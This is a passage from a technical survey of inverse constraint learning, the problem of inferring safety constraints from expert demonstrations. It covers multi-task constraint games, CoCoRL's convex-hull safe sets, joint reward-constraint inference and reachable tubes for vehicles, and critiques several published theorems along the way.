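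Other researchers have reused the game. *ILCL* (2025) replaces the costs with formulas in temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, and its constraint player uses a genetic algorithm to search for a formula. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task version to train functions that help a controller keep a system inside a safe region.

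### As safe as the expert, with or without the right constraint

Theorem 3.1 in the paper is the guarantee for a single task. After N rounds, at least one of the candidates that the constraint player has chosen leads to a policy π with

J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

Here ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, or how much more it would have gained per step by playing the best single candidate in every round. Standard algorithms bring ε̄ toward zero as the rounds go on.

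The reward half holds because the budget is always the expert's own cost, so the policy player could always choose the expert's policy. For the safety half, suppose the constraint player had chosen c* in every round. By the definition of regret, this would have gained it at most ε̄T more per round than its actual choices did. Those choices never gained anything, because each policy stayed within the expert's cost under the candidate of its round. The policies' average excess cost under c* is therefore at most ε̄T, and at least one policy does no worse than the average. (The appendix reverses the sign of the excess cost in its last inequality, but the conclusion is correct.)

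The theorem's guarantee applies only to the policy, so c may differ greatly from c*. On the nine-cell grid, a constraint that also forbids the harmless top-center cell produces exactly the expert's route. It satisfies the theorem with no error, but it would block a trip to that cell.

There is also no way to tell which of the N candidates is the good one without knowing c*, so the algorithm chooses one using validation data. Based on the proof, another option is to pick one of the N policies at random before each run, which keeps the expected excess cost to at most ε̄T. This lets the learner do the old task safely, but it doesn't give the learner a single constraint to use in a new task.

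The proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal, a point that Kim and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer. An expert that earns less reward than it could is easier to match. But safety is also judged relative to the expert, so if the expert breaks the constraint, the learner may break it by the same amount.

### Speed and position limits for a simulated ant

The first experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that earned reward for moving in the positive x direction. In one task, its speed could not exceed 0.75. In the other, it had to satisfy 0.5x − y ≤ 0, which kept it on one side of a sloping line. The learner had 20 expert trajectories for each task. The constraint it learned had to be linear and depend only on speed in the first task and only on location in the second, so the learner was effectively finding one number, either the speed limit or the slope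 of the line.

The table shows averages over three runs. It includes a version of Chou and colleagues' method that the researchers adapted for these tasks.

| Task and method | Error in the limit or slope | Reward compared with the expert | Cost compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, after 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, adapted Chou method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |
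| Position, after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, after 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, adapted Chou method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |

After ten rounds, the learner had found both numbers almost exactly and earned slightly more reward than the expert. Its cost in the speed task was a little higher than the expert's, which the theorem allows as long as some regret remains.

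The comparison is less informative about the original method of Chou and colleagues. Its random sampling is impractical when a trajectory has more than 1,000 steps and each state has about 30 dimensions, so the researchers replaced it with reinforcement learning. They also replaced the integer program with a regression and fitted the constraint only once, so the comparison was between one round of fitting and ten.

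They also repeated the experiments with noisy experts, adding random errors to every action. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraints, but its policies were as safe as the noisy experts and earned more reward. This is expected, because the theorem gives a guarantee about the policy but not about the constraint. Exact recovery in the earlier runs depended on specifying in advance which variable mattered and that the limit was linear.

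### Why one task forbids too much

With a more flexible class of constraints, a single task usually leads to the same excess of bans as in the method of Scobee and Sastry. Here the cause is the entropy bonus that most training algorithms give the policy player, which sends it to every state it can reach. Qadri and colleagues work out what an ideal constraint player would then choose. If it trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's, the best classifier is

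c(s) = log [ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)]

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The cost is infinite wherever the learner sometimes goes and the expert never does.

On the nine-cell grid, such a learner sometimes wanders through the top row, so the constraint player marks all three cells there as forbidden, although only the left one is.

Demonstrations of other tasks can correct this. If there are K tasks with the same dynamics and constraint but different rewards, the game becomes

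max over c in C, min over π₁ … π_K, max over λ₁ … λ_K ≥ 0, of Σₖ [J(π_Eₖ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc)]

All the tasks share one cost function, but each has its own multiplier, so the penalty can differ between tasks. The constraint player compares all the learners with all the experts at once. It can choose only cost functions that give every demonstrated expert a total cost of at most zero. The policy players' budget is also zero, because a new task comes without an expert whose cost the learner could measure.

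If costs are never negative, the constraint player can't mark any cell that an expert enters in any task. Expert trips to the top-center and top-right cells of the nine-cell grid would therefore leave both unmarked. The top-left corner would stay marked whether or not it was forbidden.

### Ten goals in one maze

The maze is a ten-by-ten grid with two walls, each three cells thick. The first extends down from the top and the second up from the bottom. An ant starts in the top-left or bottom-left corner and has to reach one of ten goals, one in each row of the rightmost column. To avoid the walls, it must go under the first and over the second. The ant can pass through them, but each step inside a wall incurs a cost of 1. Its reward is higher the closer it is to the goal, so an unconstrained learner goes straight through the walls.

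The learner never receives the true costs. It represents the constraint with a neural network, and a cell counts as a wall if the network's average output there is above 0.5. The researchers compared four ways of using the demonstrations and printed the resulting grids in the paper, so readers can count the mistakes.

| Basis of the constraint | Open cells marked as walls (of 64) | Goals the ant can still reach (of 10) |
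|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 3 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 16 | 4 |
| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 33 | 0 |
| All ten tasks together | 0 | 10 |

All four grids mark all 36 wall cells, so the methods differ only in which open cells they wrongly mark as walls. In an earlier workshop version of *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, however, the single-task constraint left five wall cells unmarked and would have let the ant enter them.

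Averaging fails because it works roughly like a majority vote. The ant must go down the right-hand column to reach the lower goals, so the bottom cell is on the way to only one goal. The experts for the other nine tasks never go there, so most of the ten separate constraints are likely to mark it as closed. The seventh-row cell is on the way to four goals, the sixth-row cell to five, and the fifth-row cell to six. The averaged constraint closes the column from the seventh row down and leaves the fifth and sixth rows open. Taking the maximum is even stricter, since a single constraint is enough to close a cell. When the tasks share one constraint from the start, a visit by any expert counts as evidence that the cell is open.

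Under the stricter logic of Chou and colleagues, if an expert doesn't take a shortcut through a wall, this proves only that at least one cell on the shortcut is forbidden. The multi-task learner instead treats every cell on the shortcut as suspect, and relies on experts' routes in other tasks to show which cells are allowed. This worked in the maze because those routes ran through most of the places where a learner would want to go. If neither experts nor learners visit a cell, its status depends on how the network generalizes from nearby cells.

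The multi-task learner matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, and its map of the walls improved over the next few rounds. The printed grid has no errors, though the paper describes the recovery as approximate. The evaluation used the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so it did not directly test whether the learner could handle a new goal.

### Can enough experts identify the constraint?

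Lemma 3.2 in the paper gives a condition under which demonstrations supposedly determine c* completely. Let d be the number of state-action pairs. The lemma requires d different experts, each optimal for its task. Every expert must use its whole budget and take every action in every state with some probability. No expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others'. According to the lemma, c* is then, up to scaling, the only nonzero vector v that satisfies

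v · (μᵢ − μᵢ₊₁) = 0 for i = 1, …, d − 1

where μᵢ is the occupancy measure of expert i. In other words, c* is the only direction in the null space of the differences.

The vector c* satisfies these equations because all the experts have the same cost, but it is never the only solution. The entries of every occupancy measure add up to one, so the entries of every difference add up to zero. A vector with the same number in every entry therefore also satisfies the equations, and so does c* plus any such vector.

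In the discounted setting, potential shaping also cancels in the differences. With n states, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count n dimensions of potential shaping, including the constants. Adding c* gives the null space at least n + 1 dimensions, rather than the one stated in the lemma.

The lawn robot shows what this means. List its moves in the same order as before: path to path, path to lawn, lawn to path and lawn to lawn. Any two policies that spend exactly 45% of the time on the lawn differ by a multiple of (−1, 1, 1, −1). At least three independent vectors are orthogonal to this:

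(0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, −9, 10, 1)

Only the first is the true cost. The third is the shaping term from the first section, which totals zero for every policy that starts on the path. A learner that mistook this term for the constraint, with a budget of zero, would let the robot stay on the lawn forever.

This robot can't meet the lemma's conditions, because the policies that use exactly its budget form a line segment, and of any four points on a segment, at least two are mixtures of the others. Larger environments can meet the conditions. With three states and two actions, the policies that use the whole budget usually form a flat two-dimensional region, and six experts can be the corners of a hexagon inside it. None is a mixture of the others, but the null space then has four dimensions. Requiring the d occupancy measures to be linearly independent, which is a stricter condition,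 would not fix the lemma, because there aren't d independent policies with the same cost.

The paper's appendix proves its other results but not this one. The only argument for it is in the main text, where Kim and colleagues note that d points determine a hyperplane in d dimensions. They don't account for occupancy measures lying in a lower-dimensional subset of that space.

The conditions also allow little variety among tasks. By Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula, if an expert without an entropy bonus is optimal and uses every action, its reward must be shaping plus a multiple of the constraint cost. Apart from shaping, all the experts in the lemma would then have the same task, which is to incur as much cost as the budget allows. The lawn robot is an example, since its reward is 1 plus the lawn cost. Because the observer knows the reward, they could recover the cost up to scale and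 shaping from just one such expert.

A corrected version of the lemma would be weaker. If the experts span all the policies that use exactly the budget, which requires d − n of them, the null space consists of shaping and multiples of c*. An observer who knows the dynamics can then remove the shaping, set the budget to the experts' own cost, and use one policy known to be unsafe to determine the sign. This determines exactly which policies are permissible under the current dynamics, and therefore the right behavior for any new reward.

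### Safety on average over new tasks

Kim and colleagues regard even their own condition as too demanding and offer a statistical alternative. Suppose the demonstrated tasks and all future tasks come at random from the same distribution. Theorem 3.5 states that with enough demonstrated tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the constraint player's candidates leads to policies that satisfy two bounds on average over new tasks:

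excess cost over the expert ≤ (ε̄ + 3ε)T

reward lost compared with the expert ≤ 2εT

The learner loses reward in tasks where the candidate forbids something the expert does. The candidate is compatible with every demonstrated expert, so if there are many demonstrated experts, it will probably conflict with only a small fraction ε of new ones. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the learner can lose at most 2T in each such task. The same conflicts account for 2ε of the safety bound, and the error from estimating costs on a limited number of tasks accounts for the remaining ε.

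The number of tasks this requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with 1/ε². There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to mark the cells of a ten-by-ten maze. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the step of the proof that limits conflicts with new experts needs about 3,650 tasks, and the bound in the theorem is larger because it also grows with T². The maze experiment used ten tasks, so its success owes more to the simple shape of the walls and the choice of goals than to this theorem. Running the algorithm on thousands of tasks would also take a lot of computation, because it trains a policy for every task in every round. Qadri and colleagues stopped at about 200 for this reason.

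The bounds are loose. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the safety bound allows an average excess cost of 300 even when the regret is zero, and a policy can incur at most 1,000. Because the bound limits only the average, it also permits severe violations in rare tasks.

One of the theorem's assumptions is too weak for its proof. The paper assumes that the experts' cost under c*, averaged over tasks, is at most zero, which still allows one expert to have a positive cost. But the algorithm discards every candidate under which any demonstrated expert has a positive cost, so it could discard c*. The proof needs c* to remain a candidate because it compares the learner's choices with c*. The proof works if every demonstrated expert is safe under c*.

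It also relies on c* being in the class of candidates. Liu and colleagues describe this class as side information that makes the performance guarantees possible. Without it, a cautious learner may have to stick to mixtures of behavior that experts have demonstrated.

### Whether the constraint itself matters

Kim and colleagues call constraint recovery "a red herring on realistic problems". Full identification means knowing the cost of every state and action, including those that no sensible task would lead to. A learner that will only have reasons to visit certain places can be safe without knowing about the rest. The corner of the nine-cell grid supports their view, because a learner that is wrong about the corner loses nothing as long as its tasks are trips between the other allowed cells.

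That argument depends on future tasks resembling past ones. If someone leaves a parcel in the corner and rewards the robot for fetching it, it matters whether the corner is off-limits, and no earlier demonstration has shown this. The theorem still holds despite a mistake there if such tasks are rare, but a safety constraint may be most needed in a rare task.

A recovered constraint is also easier to check than a policy, because anyone can compare a map of the learned walls with the real maze. The paper's evidence for the multi-task method is largely a comparison of this kind. Zhang and colleagues still aim to recover the constraint, but they list the scarcity of guarantees about recovery among the weaknesses of existing methods.

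Changes in the dynamics are a stronger reason to care. Suppose the lawn robot's learner adds the shaping (0, −9, 10, 1) to the true lawn cost and keeps the budget at 0.45. On firm ground, this constraint permits exactly the same policies as the true one. But if nine out of ten attempts to step onto the lawn fail, a robot that keeps trying, and stays once it succeeds, spends 47% of its time on the lawn and breaks the true limit. Its cost under the learned constraint is still about −3.8, far below the budget, because each failed attempt subtracts 9.

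## Driving demonstrations with unknown goals: safe sets and joint inference

In the maze experiment, the learner knew each expert's goal, but traffic recordings rarely include this information. One driver turns left to get home, another goes straight to get to work, and some like speed more than others, but all must obey the same rules. An observer who doesn't know what a driver wanted can't tell which alternatives the driver would have preferred, and so can't apply the counterfactual test.

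One response is to allow only behavior that the demonstrations prove safe, instead of trying to identify the constraint. Another is to infer the rewards and the constraint together, using an extra assumption to separate them.

### Mixtures of safe behavior

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take the first approach. Their method, CoCoRL, describes each policy by a list of features, such as how often a driver exceeds the speed limit. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. The feature expectations of a policy π are

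f(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

The observer knows the feature expectations of k demonstrated policies, all of which satisfy the constraints, but doesn't know the weights, the budgets, the number of constraints, or the drivers' goals.

Suppose two drivers stay within every budget, and a third picks one of them at random before each trip and copies that driver. The third driver's expected cost is a weighted average of the other two drivers' costs, so it is within budget too. The safe policies therefore form a convex set, which means that any mixture of safe policies is also safe. CoCoRL allows the learner to use every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations, which contains all their weighted averages:

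S = {π : f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1}

For example, suppose the two features are the average number of seconds per trip that a driver spends above the speed limit and the average number spent too close to the car ahead, ignoring discounting. Three drivers have feature expectations of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the hull is a triangle. A policy at (1, 0.4) is safe because it equals 0.5 of (2, 0) plus 0.4 of (0, 1), with the remaining weight of 0.1 on (0, 0). A policy at (1.5, 0.5) would need weights of 0.75 and 0.5, which sum to more than 1, so the demonstrations don't prove it is safe.

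To find the best policy in the hull for a new reward, the learner turns each side of the hull into a linear constraint. The triangle has three:

speeding ≥ 0, tailgating ≥ 0, and ½ × speeding + tailgating ≤ 1

The first two always hold. The third is an ordinary CMDP constraint that limits a total to 1, where each second of speeding adds 0.5 and each second of tailgating adds 1. Any CMDP solver can then find the best policy. The number of constraints found this way may differ from the true number.

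### What lies outside the hull

The policy at (1.5, 0.5) may still be safe. It is legal if the law allows 2 seconds of speeding and, separately, 1 second of tailgating, but illegal if the law adds the two together, as the triangle does. All three drivers comply with both versions of the law.

By the paper's Corollary 1, every policy outside the hull is unsafe under some combination of rewards and constraints that makes all the demonstrations optimal. The proof takes the hull itself as the true safe set. The hull is therefore the largest set the observer can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions.

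The corollary would hold even if the observer knew every driver's reward. If a driver's policy is optimal within the true safe set, it is also optimal within any subset that contains it. The hull is such a subset for every driver, so it could always be the true safe set. Knowing the rewards does help the observer infer what is forbidden. If the driver at (2, 0) cared only about speeding, then more than 2 seconds of it must be illegal, but this does not settle whether (1.5, 0.5) is legal.

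If we don't know the three drivers' rewards, their behavior doesn't show that anything is forbidden. Even (10, 10), which is 10 seconds of each offense, could be allowed. The driver at (2, 0) may dislike tailgating as much as they like speeding, and would then have no reason to choose (10, 10).

A fourth driver at (1.5, 0.8) would expand the hull to include (1.5, 0.5) and also let the observer conclude that (1.7, 0.9) is forbidden. This conclusion assumes that the driver is optimal for some reward that is linear in the two features, and is not indifferent among all four demonstrations. Any such reward that makes (1.5, 0.8) the best of the four is higher still at (1.7, 0.9), so the driver would have gone there if it were allowed. The counterfactual test works without a known reward in this case because the result is the same for every reward that fits. Lindner and colleagues use this argument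 in an appendix to construct the largest set of policies that must be unsafe.

The hull can also exclude very careful drivers. Without the demonstration at (0, 0), it would shrink to the line between (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a driver who never speeds or tailgates would be outside it. An observer who knew that both features could only raise costs could safely add all policies with less speeding and tailgating than some policy in the hull. CoCoRL doesn't make this assumption.

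### When the hull is large enough

A learner that stays inside the hull may get less reward than it safely could. Lindner and colleagues define regret as the best reward available in the true safe set minus the best available in the hull. Their Theorem 3 shows that this regret disappears when the demonstrations are exactly optimal, the rewards are linear in the same features as the costs, and future rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards.

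A linear reward is always highest at some corner of the safe set. Once the learner has seen a demonstration at that corner, it loses nothing. If the safe set has at most N corners, the probability of any regret on a new task is at most δ after

k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations. With separate limits on speeding and tailgating, the safe set is a rectangle with four corners, and the formula requires 349 demonstrations for δ = 0.05. This is more cautious than necessary. A corner that is best with probability p causes regret only if the demonstrations miss it and the new task needs it, which has probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. With 29 demonstrations, this is below 0.0125 for every p, so the total for four corners is below 0.05. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features, however.

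Theorem 4 covers noisy drivers instead of perfect ones. They choose a safe policy with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. According to the theorem, the regret is exactly zero with high probability after a finite number of demonstrations. This can't be right if drivers choose from a continuous range of policies, because a random choice almost never lands exactly on a corner. The proof treats a probability density as a probability. The long-run result still holds, since the demonstrations get closer and closer to every corner and the expected regret shrinks to zero.

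In practice, the observer also has to estimate each driver's feature expectations from a limited number of trips, perhaps only one at a real intersection. Lindner and colleagues give a bound on the number of trips needed to keep any violation below ε, but the proof leaves out a square in a standard inequality. With four features, four constraints, 200 drivers, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the published formula requires about 19,000 trips per driver and the corrected one about 48,000.

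### Gridworld and driving experiments

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells. Four constraints limited how often the agent could visit ten other cells. They compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL and an idealized imitation learner, which stored all the demonstrated policies and used whichever earned the most under the new reward. They repeated each test on 100 random grids.

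CoCoRL's policies were always safe and approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations increased. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even one that was given the true rewards. These methods learn a penalty, and there may be no single penalty that fits all the tasks.

With the same dynamics, CoCoRL did exactly as well as the imitation learner, even with new goals. The features in this test were the frequencies of the state-action pairs, so every reward was linear in them. A linear reward is highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration, so choosing the best demonstrated policy is as good as searching the whole hull.

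The two methods differed once the dynamics changed. In the demonstrations, the agent took a random action 20% of the time, while in the new grid its moves always succeeded. The imitation learner's old policies visited cells at different rates in the new grid and broke the constraints. CoCoRL planned for the new dynamics and stayed safe. The change was favorable because an agent in the new grid can reproduce the old visit rates by choosing random actions 20% of the time. An agent moving from a reliable grid to a noisy one might not be able to reproduce them, because it couldn't remove the noise.

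The driving experiment simulated a four-way intersection where the car could speed up, slow down, turn or go straight. The drivers had different destinations and different preferences about speed and heading. Four constraints allowed speeding in up to 20% of steps, driving too close to other cars in up to 20%, leaving the road in up to 10%, and collisions in up to 5%, so a policy that sometimes crashes could count as safe.

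| Test | CoCoRL | Idealized imitation | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks and traffic | safe | safe, with higher reward | often unsafe |
| Learn from left and right turns, then go straight | safe, with good reward | much lower reward | violations more frequent |
| Learn among defensive drivers, then drive among aggressive ones | safe | unsafe | often unsafe |

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve a high reward. When the hull was small, the optimizer sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car stopped before the intersection and received no reward. Every policy the optimizer did find satisfied the true constraints. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but they exceeded the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the IRL policies broke more constraints on the new task because the learned penalty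 was no longer the right size.

### Can the learner do anything new?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, but object that it forces the learner to replay past behavior. They argue that the learner can't generalize meaningfully and may do extremely badly on a new task.

The gridworld results support this objection, since CoCoRL did no better than the best old policy unless the dynamics changed. The driving experiment is a counterexample, because the car learned to go straight from drivers who had only turned left or right.

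It could do this because the researchers built the hull from only four features, one for each constraint, and left out the destinations. A car that goes straight can speed, tailgate, crash and leave the road as rarely as one that turns, so its policy can be inside the hull. The full list had nine features, including one for reaching the goal by going straight. This feature was zero in every demonstration of a turn, so it was also zero in any mixture of them. With all nine features, the hull would have excluded going straight, no matter how many turns the learner had seen. Lindner and colleagues write that their method also works with all the features but needs more demonstrations, and more diverse ones. For this task, some would have to show a car going straight.

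The choice of features thus determines which differences between policies the learner treats as irrelevant to safety. The guarantee also depends on this choice, because a policy that runs every red light can still be in the hull if no feature records running a red light.

Kim and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they choose a class of candidate constraints. Suppose the observer assumes that speeding and tailgating have separate limits. The observer can then conclude from the drivers at (2, 0) and (0, 1) that every policy up to (2, 1) is safe, including (1.5, 0.5). If the law combines the two offenses, this conclusion is wrong and the learner will break the law. By Corollary 1, any method that treats policies outside the hull as safe takes this kind of risk, even when all the rewards are known. The objection that CoCoRL can lose a lot of reward is correct, but the alternative avoids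 this loss only by assuming more about the constraint.

### Learning the reward and the constraint together

CoCoRL can keep a car safe without explaining why any driver acted as they did, whereas joint inference tries to recover both the drivers' goals and the rules they followed. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe joint inference as relatively unexplored and harder than inferring either goals or rules alone.

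An observer of the coin-tossing lawn robot, for example, learns only that the lawn's extra reward equals the penalty for violating the constraint, up to shaping. Both could be 0, 1 or 100. Every method of joint inference needs a rule for dividing the total between the two.

**Simple goals.** Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a single demonstration into segments. Each segment has one goal, which pays a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before that. The goal must be a state that the demonstrator visited. Each constraint keeps a feature within a fixed distance of its average over the segment:

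|f(s) − average of f| ≤ ζ

In one task, a robot moves a clamp along a pipe. The goals don't specify how the clamp should travel, so if it stays aligned with the pipe, the method can attribute this only to a constraint. The researchers demonstrated the task on a straight pipe and then had the robot plan for a pipe with several bends. An alignment rule still applies to the bent pipe, where copying the original path would fail.

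The division depends on rewards being this simple. If the demonstrator kept the clamp five centimeters from the pipe out of habit, the method could classify that habit as a constraint, because a single demonstration can't show whether the distance would vary on another attempt.

**Linear functions.** Liu and colleagues describe a method by Liu and Zhu (2022) that learns one reward and one constraint for entire trajectories. Its outer problem is to find the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, and its inner problem is to find the matching cost for each candidate reward. To ensure that each reward has exactly one matching cost, the method assumes that both are linear in known features, which makes the inner problem strictly convex.

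This doesn't make the pair unique if the same feature can appear in both functions. If both can include a term for being on the lawn, any lawn reward can be matched by an equal cost. Every such pair predicts the lawn robot's fair coin toss, so solving the outer problem can't single one out. The two lists of features must differ enough that no combination of reward features can reproduce a cost. The rank condition of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour requires the same when the costs are known.

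**As much task reward as possible.** Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, start by learning a single reward that explains the whole demonstration. They then split it into two parts:

total reward = task reward + residual

The designer specifies in advance which features a task reward may use. Among the rewards that use only those features, the method searches for the one whose best policy is closest to the policy for the total reward. The rest of the total reward becomes the constraint.

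In the main test, a robot carried an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The task reward could depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so any penalty for tilting had to go into the residual. If the task reward could also have depended on the tilt angle, it could have included that penalty. Restricting the task reward too much can instead cause the method to mistake a preference for a constraint. If a driver prefers scenic roads and the task reward may depend only on distance to the destination, the method will treat the preference as a rule against other roads.

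To use the residual on a new task, the researchers converted it back into a limit, set at the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations so that every demonstrated step was acceptable. With a limit, the constraint doesn't have to keep the weight it had in the old task. But the training formula limits only the expected cost, so a policy could exceed the limit at some steps if it stayed well below it at others.

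The method learned from 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then tested it in 6,000 environments, some with new objects. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of them, and with new objects it outperformed the next best method by up to 72%. Four of the five comparison methods were given the task reward. The fifth used the type of constraint proposed by Park and colleagues, which keeps features within their demonstrated range, and its success rate fell sharply when the object changed.

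Jang and colleagues also tested whether their method had separated the constraint from the task reward. Across 100 environments in which an agent had to reach a point, the learned constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward. The constraints learned by the other methods correlated strongly with it, so they still contained part of the old task. On a real robot arm, the method learned from 16 demonstrations to carry a bar, and the arm then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it much.

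These tests with new objects matter because the total reward is known only up to shaping. Any shaping that the task features can't express ends up in the residual, and that shaping may suit only the original object's dynamics. The results suggest that this did little harm here, though the method does not guarantee that.

### Unlabeled experts with different preferences

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, from May 2026, uses differences between experts to separate preferences from constraints. Its main example is a six-by-six grid with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. One expert prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, and neither may enter the water. The learner receives ten trajectories from each expert, shuffled together without labels.

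The method alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each trajectory is to belong to each group of experts. Then it updates every group's preferences and, like the algorithm of Scobee and Sastry, adds bans one at a time until the improvement in fit falls below a threshold.

The method correctly marked the water as forbidden and learned which terrain each expert preferred. It also marked several harmless cells as forbidden because neither expert had visited them. Requiring a ban to improve the fit in every group doesn't prevent this mistake, so in practice the threshold determines which unvisited cells remain allowed.

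On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the constraint map was 0.027. It was 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method based on Scobee and Sastry's, and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each cell is either right or wrong, these errors amount to less than one, about six, and nine wrong cells out of 25.

Separating the experts into groups accounts for little of this advantage. The researchers repeated the inference on 50 datasets, once with two groups and once with everyone in a single group. The error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a small difference compared with the variation between datasets. The fit to the demonstrations was also only slightly better with two groups. The method may do better than the others mainly because it learns a reward from the data, while the other methods need one in advance.

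The water is also easy to find in this experiment, because both experts' rewards penalized it, giving them reason to avoid it even without a ban. The method gave water a negative reward and also marked it as forbidden. An expert that avoided the water despite a strong reason to cross it would provide better evidence that it was forbidden.

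## Where a vehicle can no longer stop: learned constraints that depend on the dynamics

A car driving toward a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s². A second car that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m from the same speed. Careful drivers of both cars want to avoid the same wall, but the driver with weaker brakes has to start slowing down 10 m earlier. The drivers therefore avoid different combinations of distance and speed in their demonstrations.

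The failure set contains the states in which the violation has already happened, which here means the car has hit the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every state from which the vehicle can no longer avoid it. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is in the tube whenever the wall is closer than that.

| Speed | Tube with strong brakes (5 m/s²) | Tube with weak brakes (2.5 m/s²) |
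|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | within 2.5 m of the wall | within 5 m |
| 10 m/s | within 10 m | within 20 m |
| 20 m/s | within 40 m | within 80 m |

Two cars that differ only in their brakes have the same failure set, which here means hitting the wall. Their backward reachable tubes, the states from which a car can no longer avoid failure, differ because they depend on the brakes. Qadri and colleagues show that inverse constraint learning tends to recover the tube, even if the expert was only trying to avoid the wall. This matters little as long as the constraint is applied only to the vehicle used in the demonstrations.

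### Two constraints that permit the same policies

According to Lemma 4.1 in the paper, two experts with the same reward have the same optimal policies if one is forbidden from entering the failure set and the other is forbidden from entering the tube.

The tube includes the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set. Conversely, a policy that avoids the failure set must also stay out of the tube, because by definition no policy can prevent failure after entering the tube. The two constraints therefore permit the same policies, and since the rewards are also the same, the best policies are the same.

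The same proof works for any set that contains the failure set and fits inside the tube. Suppose the driver with strong brakes has an extra rule against being within 5 m of the wall at 10 m/s. The rule excludes no safe trips, because a car within 10 m of the wall at that speed will crash anyway. An observer therefore can't tell whether this driver has the rule, no matter how many safe trips they watch.

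The proof requires the task to last long enough for the crash to happen. If a car is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the task ends half a second later, the car has been in the tube without hitting anything. The proof also requires an expert who guards against the worst possible disturbance, because the tube is defined by that worst case. A driver who accepts a small risk of ice might enter the tube and usually avoid a crash.

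*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves a related result for environments where actions have random outcomes. It requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, so a state counts as safe only if the agent has an action whose every possible outcome is again a safe state. A filter overrides an action only if that action could lead to an unsafe state. An agent that learns with this filter can, in the limit, earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In simulated tasks, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered agents by the end.

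Their theorem assumes that the agent starts inside the safe set. A car that starts 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s has no permissible policy, whether the rule is to avoid the wall or to avoid the tube.

### Why the learner finds the tube

Unlike the lemma, Theorem 4.2 determines which of the equivalent sets an idealized learner will choose. Both the learner and the expert have an entropy bonus, and the learner starts with no constraint. A classifier then compares the states they visit. As in the maze, the ideal classifier gives a state infinite cost if the learner sometimes visits it and the expert never does.

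With no constraint and some randomness in its actions, the learner reaches every state, including those in the tube, from which a crash is inevitable. By the lemma, the expert never enters the tube, but it also acts with some randomness and so reaches every other state. The cost is therefore infinite on the tube and finite outside it, so the learner recovers the tube in a single round.

The theorem assumes that the expert visits every safe state, which randomness alone doesn't guarantee. For example, a car inside a courtyard with walls on all sides could drive around safely forever, so most of the courtyard is outside the tube. But an expert who starts outside the courtyard can't get in without crashing. A simulated learner with no constraint may be able to pass through the walls, as the ant could in the maze, and the classifier would then give the whole courtyard infinite cost. To rule this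 out, the theorem requires experts who start in enough places to reach every safe state by a safe route.

An expert that always takes the best route visits far fewer states, so the learner would mark harmless states as forbidden along with the tube, as it did on the nine-cell grid.

The theorem also assumes an exact solver. In practice, the classifier is a neural network trained on limited data and with a limited range of outputs, so it can't give any state infinite cost. Someone has to choose a cutoff above which a state counts as unsafe, and that choice affects where the boundary falls.

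The learner's result also depends on which variables the constraint can use. Of two cars at the same distance from the wall, one may be safe and the other unsafe because it is going too fast to stop. A constraint on position alone can't distinguish them. If some of the expert drivers creep up to the wall, the only positions that no expert occupies are those inside it. A learner limited to position would then recover the wall itself, however well the car brakes.

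Qadri and colleagues suggest generalizing this remedy by learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics and for which the new vehicle can match the expert's behavior. The features must still be able to describe the failure. A vehicle may take a bend safely at one speed and tip over at another, so position alone would not be enough to describe that failure.

### A round obstacle and two vehicles

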